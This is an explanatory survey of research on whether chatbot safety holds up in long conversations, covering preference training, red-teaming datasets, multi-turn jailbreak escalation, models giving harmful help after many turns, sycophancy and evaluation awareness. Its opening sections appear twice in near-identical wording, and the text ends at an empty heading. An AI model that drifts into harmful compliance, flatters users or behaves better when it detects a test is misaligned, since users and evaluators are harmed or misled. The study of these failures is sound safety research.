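# Conversational safety in large language models and whether it carries over to deployment

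## What conversational safety means and how it became a research aim

Conversational safety is the aim that a language model should respond safely to single messages, throughout a conversation, and across several conversations. A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a passage is likely to continue. A chatbot is such a model set up to reply in a dialogue. Developers train chatbots further to decline certain requests and to answer people in trouble with care. Researchers disagree about whether training that works at the first message still works at the fortieth.

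What counts as a failure depends on the span of time. A failure within one reply is fairly easy to identify, such as an insult or a wrong dose of medicine. Over one conversation, a model can refuse a request and later grant it, or give a series of unobjectionable answers that together amount to something it would have refused to provide all at once. Over weeks of conversations, a person can be harmed even if no single transcript would alarm a reader. A common example is emotional reliance, which means attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

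Some users bring about these failures deliberately, while others run into them without asking for anything a rule forbids. Suppose a homework tutor is under instructions never to give out finished answers. A pupil who wants one anyway asks for it and is refused, then asks for a hint, a bigger hint, and a "check" of a line he has not written. By the ninth message he has the answer. Another user asks a chatbot whether her novel is any good, and it encourages her. She comes back every evening for a month for more encouragement, and stops showing drafts to the friend who would have told her that the middle drags.

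Refusing is the obvious defence against the pupil, but it doesn't help the novelist. A developer who simply makes a model refuse more often will also make it decline more harmless requests, which is usually called over-refusal.

### How a chat model arrives at a reply

A chat model does not retain earlier messages between replies, so for each reply, software joins the whole conversation so far into one text, which the model continues. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes this process for Sparrow, a model that DeepMind built to answer questions in dialogue. Sparrow's input combines a hand-written prompt that demonstrates good behaviour, the dialogue so far and the name of the next speaker, and the model writes what comes next.

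A request made forty messages into a conversation is a different input from the same request made at the start, because the model also receives the earlier messages. The prefix is the part of the conversation before the reply being tested, including the model's own earlier replies. If the assistant has already yielded to the user in those replies, the model has to continue a text in which the assistant yields.

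A language model learns to decline requests during post-training, the later training that shapes how it behaves with users, rather than during its initial training on text. The best-known form of post-training relies on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for departing too far from how it behaved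 before this step.

The reward model assigns a number r(x, y) to a reply y that follows a prompt x. Training fits these numbers so that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. In the final step, the model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response and the episode ends, so nothing the user might write next affects the score. Chat made up only 8.4% of the prompts when the contractors sorted them by use.

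Preference training can take context into account, because the prompt x can itself be a dialogue. Glaese and colleagues define Sparrow's training goal as maximizing the average of R(s | c), where R is the reward for a statement s given the preceding conversation c, and c is drawn from a collection D of conversations. Long conversations take longer to collect, so D contains few of them and they have little weight in the average. R also doesn't count what happens after s, so the model loses no reward at the time for a reply that is fine in itself but makes the next request harder to refuse.

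### From dialogue to single prompts and back

Researchers working on earlier generations of chatbots treated safety as a problem of dialogue, but the data they inherited were mostly single remarks. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had about 150,000 Wikipedia comments and 8,000 offensive messages that earlier researchers had gathered for dialogue systems, all without any surrounding conversation. The team, at Facebook AI Research (Facebook is now Meta), paid crowdworkers to chat with several bots and provoke them into saying something offensive. This was an early example of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. The team collected 5,784 conversations, each 14 turns long, counting both sides. Workers marked about 40% of all the messages as offensive, and a third of those came from the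 bots. To provoke the bots, workers usually said something offensive first or asked an improper question.

Xu and colleagues also described two ways to make a chatbot safer, and the choice between them is still open. A developer can add a separate classifier that checks both the user's messages and the model's, and substitutes a stock reply or a change of subject when it finds something unsafe. Or the developer can rewrite the training examples so that the model learns to answer that way by itself, an approach they call "baked-in" safety. The classifier is easy to improve without changing the model, but anyone who downloads an openly released model can leave the classifier off. The work hardly covered long conversations, because training cut the base model's context to 128 tokens, very roughly a hundred words. They also left out the question of how a bot should answer a user who speaks of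 self-harm.

A year later, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) included users in crisis in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, which sorts the harms of chatbots into three kinds. In the Tay effect, a system produces offensive content itself. It is named after a Microsoft bot that the company withdrew within a day in 2016. In the ELIZA effect, named after an early program that turned people's statements back on them, a system goes along with harmful things the user says. In the impostor effect, a system gives unsafe advice in a situation such as a medical emergency. They argue that the ELIZA and impostor effects are specific to conversation, because whether a reply such as "I agree with you!" is harmful depends on what it answers. They also discuss long-term harm, but their main example is the strengthening of stereotypes across society, and they do not yet consider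 one user's slow decline over weeks.

Then, in 2022, the large laboratories published their methods within a few months of each other. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google dialogue model that generated several candidate replies, discarded those that scored too low for safety and gave the user the best of the rest. The safety data came from 8,000 conversations in which crowdworkers chatted naturally, raised sensitive subjects or tried to provoke unsafe replies. Other workers judged every reply in context. Google aimed for 5 to 10 turns in these conversations, compared with 14 to 30 in those used to judge whether the model was sensible and interesting. The safety test used only 1,458 turns from 1,166 adversarial conversations, an average of about 1.25 each.

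Even those lengths depend on what counts as a turn. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) uses the same 8,000 conversations and gives their maximum length as five turns, presumably because it counts a message and its answer as one turn. In the stricter sense, a turn is one message, from either the user or the model. A reader who compares two papers without checking how each defines a turn can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

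Anthropic's team came closer to training on conversations as people have them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers choose between two replies at every step and continue from the one they chose. People who were asking for help chose the better reply. Red-teamers chose the more harmful one, so their conversations got steadily worse. Bai and colleagues advise others not to copy this because, although it was a good way to explore bad behaviour, it was probably a poor way to teach good behaviour. One of their results is evidence against the idea that later turns are a blind spot. The model that predicted people's choices was somewhat more accurate on the opening reply than on later ones, but its accuracy hardly changed after that. The conversations were too short for me to put much weight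 on this result.

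## What conversational safety means and how it became a research aim

Conversational safety is the aim that a language model should respond safely throughout a conversation and across several, as well as to a single message. A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text how a passage is likely to continue. A chatbot is a language model used to continue a dialogue, one reply at a time. Developers train chatbots further to decline certain requests and to answer people in trouble with care. Researchers disagree about whether training that works at the first message still works at the fortieth.

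What counts as a failure depends on the span of time. Within one reply, a failure is fairly easy to identify, such as an insult or a wrong dose of medicine. Over one conversation, a model can refuse a request and later grant it, or give a series of unobjectionable answers that together provide something it would have refused to give all at once. Over weeks of conversations, the harm lies in what happens to the person, even if no single transcript would alarm a reader. A common example is emotional reliance, which means attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

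These failures can happen whether or not the user is trying to cause them. For example, a pupil wants an answer from a homework tutor that has been instructed never to give finished ones. When it refuses, he asks for a hint, then a bigger hint, then for the tutor to "check" a line he has not written, and by his ninth message he has the answer. Another user makes only requests that the rules allow. She asks a chatbot whether her novel is any good, it encourages her, and she comes back every evening for a month for more encouragement. She stops showing drafts to the friend who would have told her that the middle drags.

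Refusing is the obvious defence against the pupil, but it doesn't help the novelist. If a developer simply makes a model refuse more often, the model will also decline more harmless requests, which is usually called over-refusal.

### How a chat model arrives at a reply

A chat model keeps no record of a conversation between replies, so each time a reply is due, software joins everything so far into one text for the model to continue. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes the input for Sparrow, a model that DeepMind built to answer questions in dialogue. The input combines a hand-written prompt that demonstrates good behaviour, the dialogue up to that point and the name of the next speaker.

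The same request is a different input forty messages into a conversation than at the start, because the input also includes the earlier messages. The part of a conversation before the reply being tested is called the prefix, and it includes the model's own earlier replies. If the assistant has already given in to the user, the model has to continue a text in which the assistant gives in.

Post-training teaches a model to decline requests, which learning from text alone does not reliably do. This later training shapes how the model behaves with users, and its best-known form relies on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. The contractors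 then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. Finally, the language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started.

The reward model assigns a number r(x, y) to a reply y that follows a prompt x. Training fits these numbers so that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. In the final step, the model replies to a prompt, the reward model scores the reply and the episode ends, so the score doesn't depend on anything the user might write next. Chat also made up only 8.4% of the prompts when the contractors sorted them by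 use.

Preference training can take context into account, because x can itself be a dialogue. Glaese and colleagues define Sparrow's goal as maximizing the average of R(s | c), where R is the reward for a statement s given the conversation c before it, and c comes from a distribution D of conversations. Long conversations have little weight in this average because they take longer to collect and so are rare in D. R also doesn't account for what happens after s, so the model loses no reward at the time for a reply that is fine in itself but makes the next request harder to refuse.

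### From dialogue to single prompts and back

Researchers who worked on chatbots before the present generation treated safety as a problem about dialogue, but the data available to them were mostly isolated messages. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, had about 150,000 Wikipedia comments and 8,000 offensive messages that earlier researchers had gathered for dialogue systems, all without any surrounding conversation. The team, at Facebook AI Research (the company is now Meta), had crowdworkers chat with several bots and try to provoke them into saying something offensive. This was an early case of what the field now calls red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. The team collected 5,784 conversations of 14 turns each, counting both sides. Workers marked about 40% of all the messages as offensive, and a third of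 those came from the bots. To provoke the bots, workers usually said something offensive first or asked an improper question.

Xu and colleagues also described a choice that is still open. A developer can add a separate classifier that checks both the user's and the model's messages, and gives a stock reply or changes the subject when it flags one. Or the developer can rewrite the training examples so that the model learns to respond that way by itself, which they call "baked-in" safety. A developer can easily improve the classifier without changing the model, but anyone who downloads an openly released model can leave the classifier out. The work barely covered long conversations, because training cut the base model's context to 128 tokens, very roughly a hundred words. They also set aside how a bot should respond to a user who talks about self-harm.

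Research began to address users in crisis the following year. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) sort chatbot harms into three types. The Tay effect, named after a bot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016, occurs when a system produces offensive content itself. The ELIZA effect, named after an early program that reflected people's statements back to them, occurs when a system goes along with harmful things the user says. The impostor effect occurs when a system gives unsafe advice in a situation such as a medical emergency. They argue that the ELIZA and impostor effects are specific to conversation, because a reply such as "I agree with you!" looks harmless until one sees the message it answers. They also discuss long-term harm, but their leading example is reinforcing stereotypes across society, and they do not consider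 one user's gradual decline over weeks.

In 2022, the large laboratories published their methods within a few months of each other. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022) describes a Google dialogue model that generated several candidate replies, discarded those that scored too low for safety and gave the user the best of the rest. The safety data came from 8,000 conversations in which crowdworkers chatted naturally, raised sensitive subjects or tried to get unsafe replies from the model. Other workers judged every reply in its context. Google wanted these conversations to last 5 to 10 turns, compared with 14 to 30 for the conversations used to judge whether the model was sensible and interesting. The safety test used only 1,458 turns from 1,166 adversarial conversations, an average of about 1.25 per conversation.

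Even those lengths depend on what counts as a turn. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) used the same 8,000 conversations and gave their maximum length as five turns, presumably because they counted a message and its reply as one turn. In the stricter sense, a turn is a single message from either the user or the model. A reader who compares two papers without checking which definition each uses can easily be off by a factor of two.

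In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic came closer to training on conversations as people have them. Crowdworkers saw two replies at every step, chose one and continued from there. People asking for help chose the better reply, while red-teamers chose the more harmful one, so the red-teamers' conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues advise others not to copy this because, although it helped them explore bad behaviour, it was probably a poor way to teach good behaviour. The model that predicted people's choices was somewhat more accurate on the opening reply than on later ones, but its accuracy hardly changed after that. This is evidence against the idea that later turns are a blind spot, though it is limited because the conversations were short, typically yielding about four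 comparisons each.

The same company's red-teaming data also consist mostly of short conversations. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They had asked the workers for about four turns per conversation, where a turn apparently means a message and its reply, and most conversations lasted one to four turns. Preference training helped in conversations of this length. Models that had it became harder to attack successfully as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the other kinds of model showed no such trend.

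Sparrow, a model DeepMind described in September 2022, had 23 written rules, including one against claiming to have feelings. Participants each tried to talk the model into breaking one rule, and they succeeded in 8% of conversations. Sparrow also trained on dialogues with itself, each up to 12 statements long.

After that, the standard tests moved away from dialogue. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, report that most safety benchmarks, the shared test sets researchers use to compare models, score the answer to one harmful prompt at a time. They are arguing for longer tests, so their account is not neutral. Single prompts are attractive because every model can be given the same list, whereas a live conversation takes a different course with each model, which makes the scores hard to compare. Multi-turn work has picked up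 again since 2024, though Salmani and Lewis put the usual length of such tests at three to ten turns, roughly the length Google was using in 2022.

### What the tests count

A single-turn test sends one message and judges one reply. A multi-turn test runs or continues a conversation of several messages. Because people are slow and expensive, a language model often plays the user, called a simulated user, and a judge model, which is a language model or classifier, labels the replies as safe or unsafe.

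Researchers report results as one of two rates, and neither can be calculated from the other. The safe-response rate is the share of a model's replies that a judge labels safe. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of whole conversations, in which a tester obtains a harmful reply. If a model gives nineteen safe replies and one harmful one in a conversation, its safe-response rate is 95%, but the attack success rate, counted by conversation, is 100%. Sparrow's 8% is a share of conversations, whereas LaMDA's safety score is a share of replies.

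Both figures also depend on the assumption that someone can say what is safe. Homan and colleagues had 252 paid raters judge the chatbot's last reply in 1,340 conversations, with at least 60 raters for each. In one two-line exchange, the user made a remark about lynching and the bot answered cheerfully. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. A judge model returns a single label for such a case, which hides the disagreement.

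The deployed system that the public uses also differs from a model tested on its own, because it combines the model with instructions, classifiers, memory, monitoring and product rules. The real conversations people have with this system are its production traffic. In a deployment simulation, a developer gives an unreleased model the openings of such conversations to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. These openings look real, which may make the test harder for the model to recognize. Recognizing a test, called evaluation awareness, could make the results too favorable if the model behaves better when it detects one.

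### Where researchers differ

Papers and public statements, such as OpenAI's August 2025 statement on long conversations, show what researchers and companies argue, but not how many people in the field agree or how many think that safety over weeks of use is important or tractable. The raters in Homan's study were contracted members of the public and were not asked about this.

Four views recur in debates about conversational safety. Some researchers think that long conversations themselves weaken safety, making a model more likely to give in to harmful requests as the exchange goes on. Sceptics reply that length mostly gives a determined user more attempts, one of which will eventually succeed even if the model has not changed. Others think that attackers get too much attention and that the main harm builds up slowly in ordinary use. Still others doubt that any model will be reliable enough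 alone, and would focus on building safeguards around it.

They disagree on three questions. Can training make safe behaviour last through a long conversation? Do the tests, which use simulated users and judge models, measure what happens in a real one? Are users of the product safer when its model does better on the tests?

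## The case that long conversations weaken safety

If earlier messages in a conversation make a model more likely to grant a harmful request, a good score on single messages does not reliably predict safe behavior later in the conversation, and developers need to treat conversation length as a separate safety problem.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about users in distress, acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it may give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI was working on a remedy at the time. The admission carries some weight because the company can see its own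 production traffic and had little to gain from admitting the problem. But OpenAI gave no figures, didn't define a long conversation, and didn't estimate how often the safeguards fail in one.

The research is more mixed than some commentators suggest. In Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense*, Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, says research clearly shows that safety mechanisms work "less and less the longer the conversation is".

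Salmani and Lewis begin with lawsuits and news reports in which harm followed weeks or months of use, and note that the harmful reply is rarely the first. They acknowledge that these accounts don't establish a cause. One chatbot they list, an eating-disorder helper called Tessa, followed fixed rules, so it can't have drifted the way a language model might.

### A hundred messages with a persistent user

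The most direct evidence is Salmani and Lewis's own experiment. They tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, Llama-3.2-3B from Meta and Gemma-4-26B from Google. Each conversation opened with one of two harmful requests, either for medical advice that should come from a clinician or for dangerous information about building a weapon. A simulated user then kept pursuing the same goal until the conversation ended. This user was a second copy of the model under test with different instructions, so both sides were equally capable. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

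Salmani and Lewis measure length as depth, which is a message's position in the conversation. The user's opening request is at depth 0 and the model's replies are at odd depths, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

In the short experiment, the model wrote two alternative replies to the opening request, the user wrote two follow-ups to each, and both sides kept branching until depth 11. Each tree contained 2,048 complete conversations, and Salmani and Lewis generated ten trees for every pairing of model and request. Because the number of conversations doubles with each message, they could not branch this way in long conversations, so they followed 2,500 single paths to depth 101 for each pairing. The table gives the safe-response rates.

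| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In all six pairings, the rate fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at the sixth (depth 11) and 15–44% at the 51st (depth 101). The decline began around the second reply. On average, the rate fell about 47 percentage points by the sixth reply and another 19 over the next 45. Most of the drop happened within a dozen messages, which is not much longer than an ordinary multi-turn test. The main additional finding from the long runs is that the models did not recover.

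If a long conversation only gave the user more attempts at an unchanged model, the rate should stay level from one depth to the next. But the conversations continued after an unsafe reply, and a model that has given one unsafe reply may keep giving them. The rate would then fall with depth even if the chance of a first unsafe reply never rose. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future tests also record the time to the first unsafe reply, which would help separate these possibilities.

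Salmani and Lewis used Llama Guard to label the simulated user's messages as well as the model's. As the conversations went on, it marked more of the user's messages safe, and after depth 30 or 40 the share was at or above half much of the time. Meanwhile, the model's replies kept getting less safe. If a model reacted only to the latest message, its replies should have become safer as the user's messages became milder. Salmani and Lewis take the difference between these trends as a sign that the accumulated history matters.

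Salmani and Lewis caution that a message that looks safe to a classifier can still serve a harmful goal, for example as an innocent-looking follow-up that makes sense only given the earlier messages. The labels measure how harmful a message appears, which may differ from how effective it is. They also do not claim that length itself causes the decline, because conversation depth, the accumulated user messages and the model's earlier replies all increase together.

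The models are also small by current standards, and the experiment used only two requests, so it can show that a decline happens but not how common it is. No person checked the labels, and a classifier that reads a whole hostile conversation may judge a late reply more harshly than the same words on their own. Salmani and Lewis made an initial comparison of scoring replies with and without the conversation, but they leave other judges and human raters to future work. The first-reply rates in the short experiment come from just 20 replies each, two per tree, so the difference between 85% and 100% is three replies.

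### Earlier concessions stay in the text

The simplest explanation for such a decline is that the model's own earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so one concession makes the next more likely. Salmani and Lewis suggest this cause but didn't isolate it. Other researchers have isolated it by keeping the request the same and changing only the conversation before it.

*Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested how conversation history affects models' responses to computer security requests. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, received 50 requests that could equally come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The models complied fully 75.3% of the time with no history, 81.0% after an invented history in which the assistant had accepted such a request, and 57.8% after one in which it had refused.

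Conversation history did affect compliance, but an earlier refusal had a larger effect than an earlier acceptance. A refusal lowered compliance by 17.5 points, while an acceptance raised it by less than 6, and that smaller change varied when Yang and colleagues repeated the test. The history didn't have to concern the same subject to have an effect. In a smaller control with 20 requests, compliance was 42% after a refusal, 68% after the assistant had accepted something unrelated and 77% after it had accepted something related. Even after a refusal, the models complied with 397 out of 400 requests that had a plainly legitimate purpose.

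In a separate part of the study, a longer lead-up made six of the eight models less compliant. Yang and colleagues led up to the request through a dialogue that broke the task into stages, and overall compliance fell from 74.2% to 57.2%. Of the replies that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% referred to the earlier dialogue, compared with 5% of those that still complied. Some models apparently used the history to recognize where the conversation was going. Compliance with legitimate requests also fell, from 199 out of 200 to 180.

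Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar causal effect in their study of attacks, *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. When they kept the final request fixed, altering the history alone changed whether a model complied, and a refusal anywhere in the history made compliance less likely. In one small model, they also found that the internal activity associated with refusing weakened from turn to turn as the conversation moved towards a harmful answer.

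The same thing happens on tasks unrelated to safety. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the number of mistakes already in a model's record during long tasks. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

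Reasoning does not reliably prevent safety failures. In *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, Kasu, Lukas and Poppi collected 450 conversations with three small reasoning models. In some, the model settled on an unsafe answer and repeated it for the rest of the conversation. In some failures, the model recognized the violation in its written reasoning but committed it anyway in its visible reply.

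Other models do recover. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 medical conversations, each with three model replies, in which the user says they intend to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first reply to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. About a fifth of the conversations that were unsafe at the second reply were safe again at the third. Even so, 61.4% of the conversations that began with a safe reply later turned unsafe. One model gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%), yet 96.2% of its conversations that began safely later turned unsafe, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the conversation history, because the user's second message asked for something new. The unsafe rate at the second reply ranged from 21.5% to 79.9%, depending on the kind of follow-up.

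The effect of a harmful history also depends on the model. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, gave 17 models a record of three harmful actions already taken and a choice of four next steps, two of them safe. Under neutral instructions, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never chose a harmful step in 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose one in 76% of scenarios, which dropped to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado reordered the options. But with different instructions from the operator, four of those six Anthropic and OpenAI models chose a harmful step more than 90% of the time.

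This mechanism has the best experimental support of those proposed, but it better explains why a lapse continues than why it begins. Nearly every first reply in Salmani and Lewis's conversations was safe. If those replies were refusals, Yang and colleagues' results suggest that they should have made the next refusal more likely, so something else has to produce the first concession.

### First instructions lose influence

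A company that builds a product on a language model usually gives it standing instructions in a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation. The homework tutor's rule against giving finished answers would go there. As the conversation grows, that rule becomes a smaller share of the text the model reads.

This argument also has a mathematical version. To produce each token (a word or part of one), a language model gives every earlier token an attention weight, and these weights add up to 1. If the model spread them evenly, an instruction of s tokens in a text of t tokens would receive a share of s/t. A 200-token instruction would get 20% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a text of 20,000.

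Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested whether instructions fade during a conversation. They gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts and let them talk to each other for eight rounds, or sixteen messages. At each round they asked one copy a test question and used a program to check whether it still followed its prompt, for instance by answering in French. Across 200 pairs of prompts, the model (Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters) gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow the other copy's, which it could pick up only from the conversation.

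They then measured attention in a smaller model from the same family. The system prompt's share stayed almost constant while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply from one round to the next, instead of falling along the smooth s/t curve. They explain this by saying that a model's own words stay close to what its instructions would produce, while the other speaker brings in text from outside. They say they observed only that attention and obedience fall together. Their remedy gives some support for a causal link, because artificially raising the attention on the system prompt kept the model closer to its instructions, though it somewhat reduced general performance.

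Later theoretical work supports this idea. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) derives the same 1/t decline for evenly spread attention and reports an experiment consistent with attention decay causing the drift. But it also gives a reason not to infer a token's influence from its attention weight. Some tokens, known as attention sinks, receive a great deal of weight but carry no information specific to the prompt.

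Experiments have shown that instructions fade, at least in models from 2023. It is much less certain that this explains a decline in safety. A rule to answer in French is in the prompt, whereas a model's refusal to help build a weapon comes mostly from post-training, which changes the model's parameters. Those parameters stay the same throughout a conversation. Fading attention could explain why the homework tutor stops following its rule, but it doesn't directly explain why a model would stop refusing as it was trained to. Salmani and Lewis's explanation is that safety training uses short examples, which long conversations hardly resemble. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

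*SafeMT* (2025) tests models that accept images as well as text in conversations of two, four, six and eight turns, and finds more harmful replies in the longer ones. A separate moderator that reminded the models of the safety policy during the dialogue reduced the problem. This is indirect evidence that the policy's influence weakens over a long conversation, but a reminder might help even if it had not weakened, by adding another reason to refuse.

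Researchers also disagree about whether the fading continues indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (2025) treats drift as a random process that settles at a steady level. It measures drift as the gap between the probabilities a tested model assigns to its next words and those assigned by a reference model that keeps to the goal. The paper studies loss of information from the conversation, which it distinguishes from departure from intended values, so the steady level may not apply to safety. In Salmani and Lewis's conversations, replies were still becoming less safe near depth 101.

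If a model's initial instructions lose their influence during a long conversation, the effect on safety depends on what those instructions were, and the model can even become safer. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) describes long dialogues with models instructed to play a character. At the start, these models answered harmful requests more often than the same models without a character. As the dialogue went on, they refused more of these requests and behaved more like the models without a character. The most likely explanation is that the character's harmful influence faded. When the user kept addressing the character itself, the models also refused harmless requests more often.

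### The model adapts to the user's framing

People who talk for long enough tend to pick up each other's assumptions, and training a chatbot to please users makes it more likely to do the same. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter the user sycophancy. On this account, safety can weaken without repeated pressure from the user, because each reply accepts a little more of the user's description of the situation, until a request that was plainly harmful at the start seems reasonable in that context.

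In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and about requests that one model complies with and another refuses, had each model debate another for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7% of cases, and in 72.7% when the other model used a deliberate persuasion technique. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 24.9% and 27.2%.

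Researchers measured both the models' stated views and their behavior in tasks where choosing an action implied taking a position. During one-sided persuasion lasting from two to ten rounds, the stated views of GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed early and then levelled off, while their behavior kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Grok 4's stated views shifted in 27.2% of cases after it read long political texts, even though no one was trying to persuade it.

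These shifts are large, but they aren't all towards harm. A model that begins by complying and ends by refusing also counts as a shift. The results show that models' positions are unstable over ten rounds of argument, but not that safety declines.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied conditions closer to ordinary use. Over two weeks, 38 US students each held one continuous conversation with a chatbot, averaging 90 queries. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, giving them either the conversation or a profile summarizing what the chatbot had learned about the user. They measured how often the models failed to tell the person asking that they had done anything wrong. The profile raised this kind of agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. The conversation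 raised it by 25% in Llama 4 Scout. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

Knowing about the user seems to have mattered more than the length of the conversation. In three of the five models, the largest increase in agreeableness came from a profile, which is much shorter than the conversation it summarizes. But Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after invented conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so in that model at least some of the effect came from having a history at all. A product with memory has both a history and information about the user, so either effect could make it more agreeable to the novelist who returns every evening for encouragement.

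*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) tracks the opinions of models in discussion with one another. Models with no assigned side settled at their own characteristic positions and did not become more extreme. Several models assigned a side moved towards neutrality, though Grok kept its assigned side. A person with something to gain is a different sort of partner from another model, but the result counts against the idea that conversation by itself pushes models to extremes.

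Researchers have measured how models adapt their opinions to users and flatter them. Salmani and Lewis suggest that this adaptation also leads models to give harmful help, but this has not been established.

### Calculating when a conversation will turn

Physicists at George Washington University have tried to predict when a model will fail. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) represents pieces of text as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and measures how strongly two vectors align by their dot product. In this account, the model produces either a good or a bad kind of output, whichever aligns better with a weighted sum of all the text so far, including the prompt.

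At first the prompt favours B. But each B that the model writes joins the text. If B aligns more strongly with D than with itself (B·D > B·B, which is possible because a dot product also grows with the length of the vectors), then every good output shifts the sum slightly towards D. Leaving out the attention weights, which the full formula includes, the output tips after roughly

n* = A·(B − D) / B·(D − B)

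good outputs. The numerator is the lead that the prompt gives to B, and the denominator is how much of that lead each good output uses up. With a lead of 12 and a loss of 0.5 each time, the output turns bad after 24. Anything the user adds changes the sum, so text that aligns with D brings the tipping point forward and text that opposes it delays it. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) applies this by recalculating n* at every turn.

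Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, report good agreement between a version of the theory and several families of models. They conclude that many failures are a "foreseeable engineering risk", which would matter to a court deciding who is responsible for one. The evidence so far is limited for such a broad conclusion. The original study compared the formula with observed tipping points for 18 combinations of model and prompt. The follow-up found that the other parts of a transformer, the design behind current language models, moved the tipping point by only about one step, but it used random weights rather than learned ones. Anyone applying the formula also has to decide in advance which vectors represent good and bad output, which is far easier in a constructed example than in a real conversation about someone's medication.

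Even if the theory is correct, length does not make every conversation dangerous. A conversation that starts well never reaches a tipping point if B aligns more strongly with itself than with D.

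## The case that long conversations mostly give more attempts

Sceptics accept that people get more harmful answers out of long conversations, but they doubt that length is the cause. If a model gives a harmful answer once in every fifty tries, someone who tries fifty times will probably get one, whether in one conversation or fifty. People also learn from refusals and reword their requests, so their later attempts tend to be better.

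### What repeated attempts can explain

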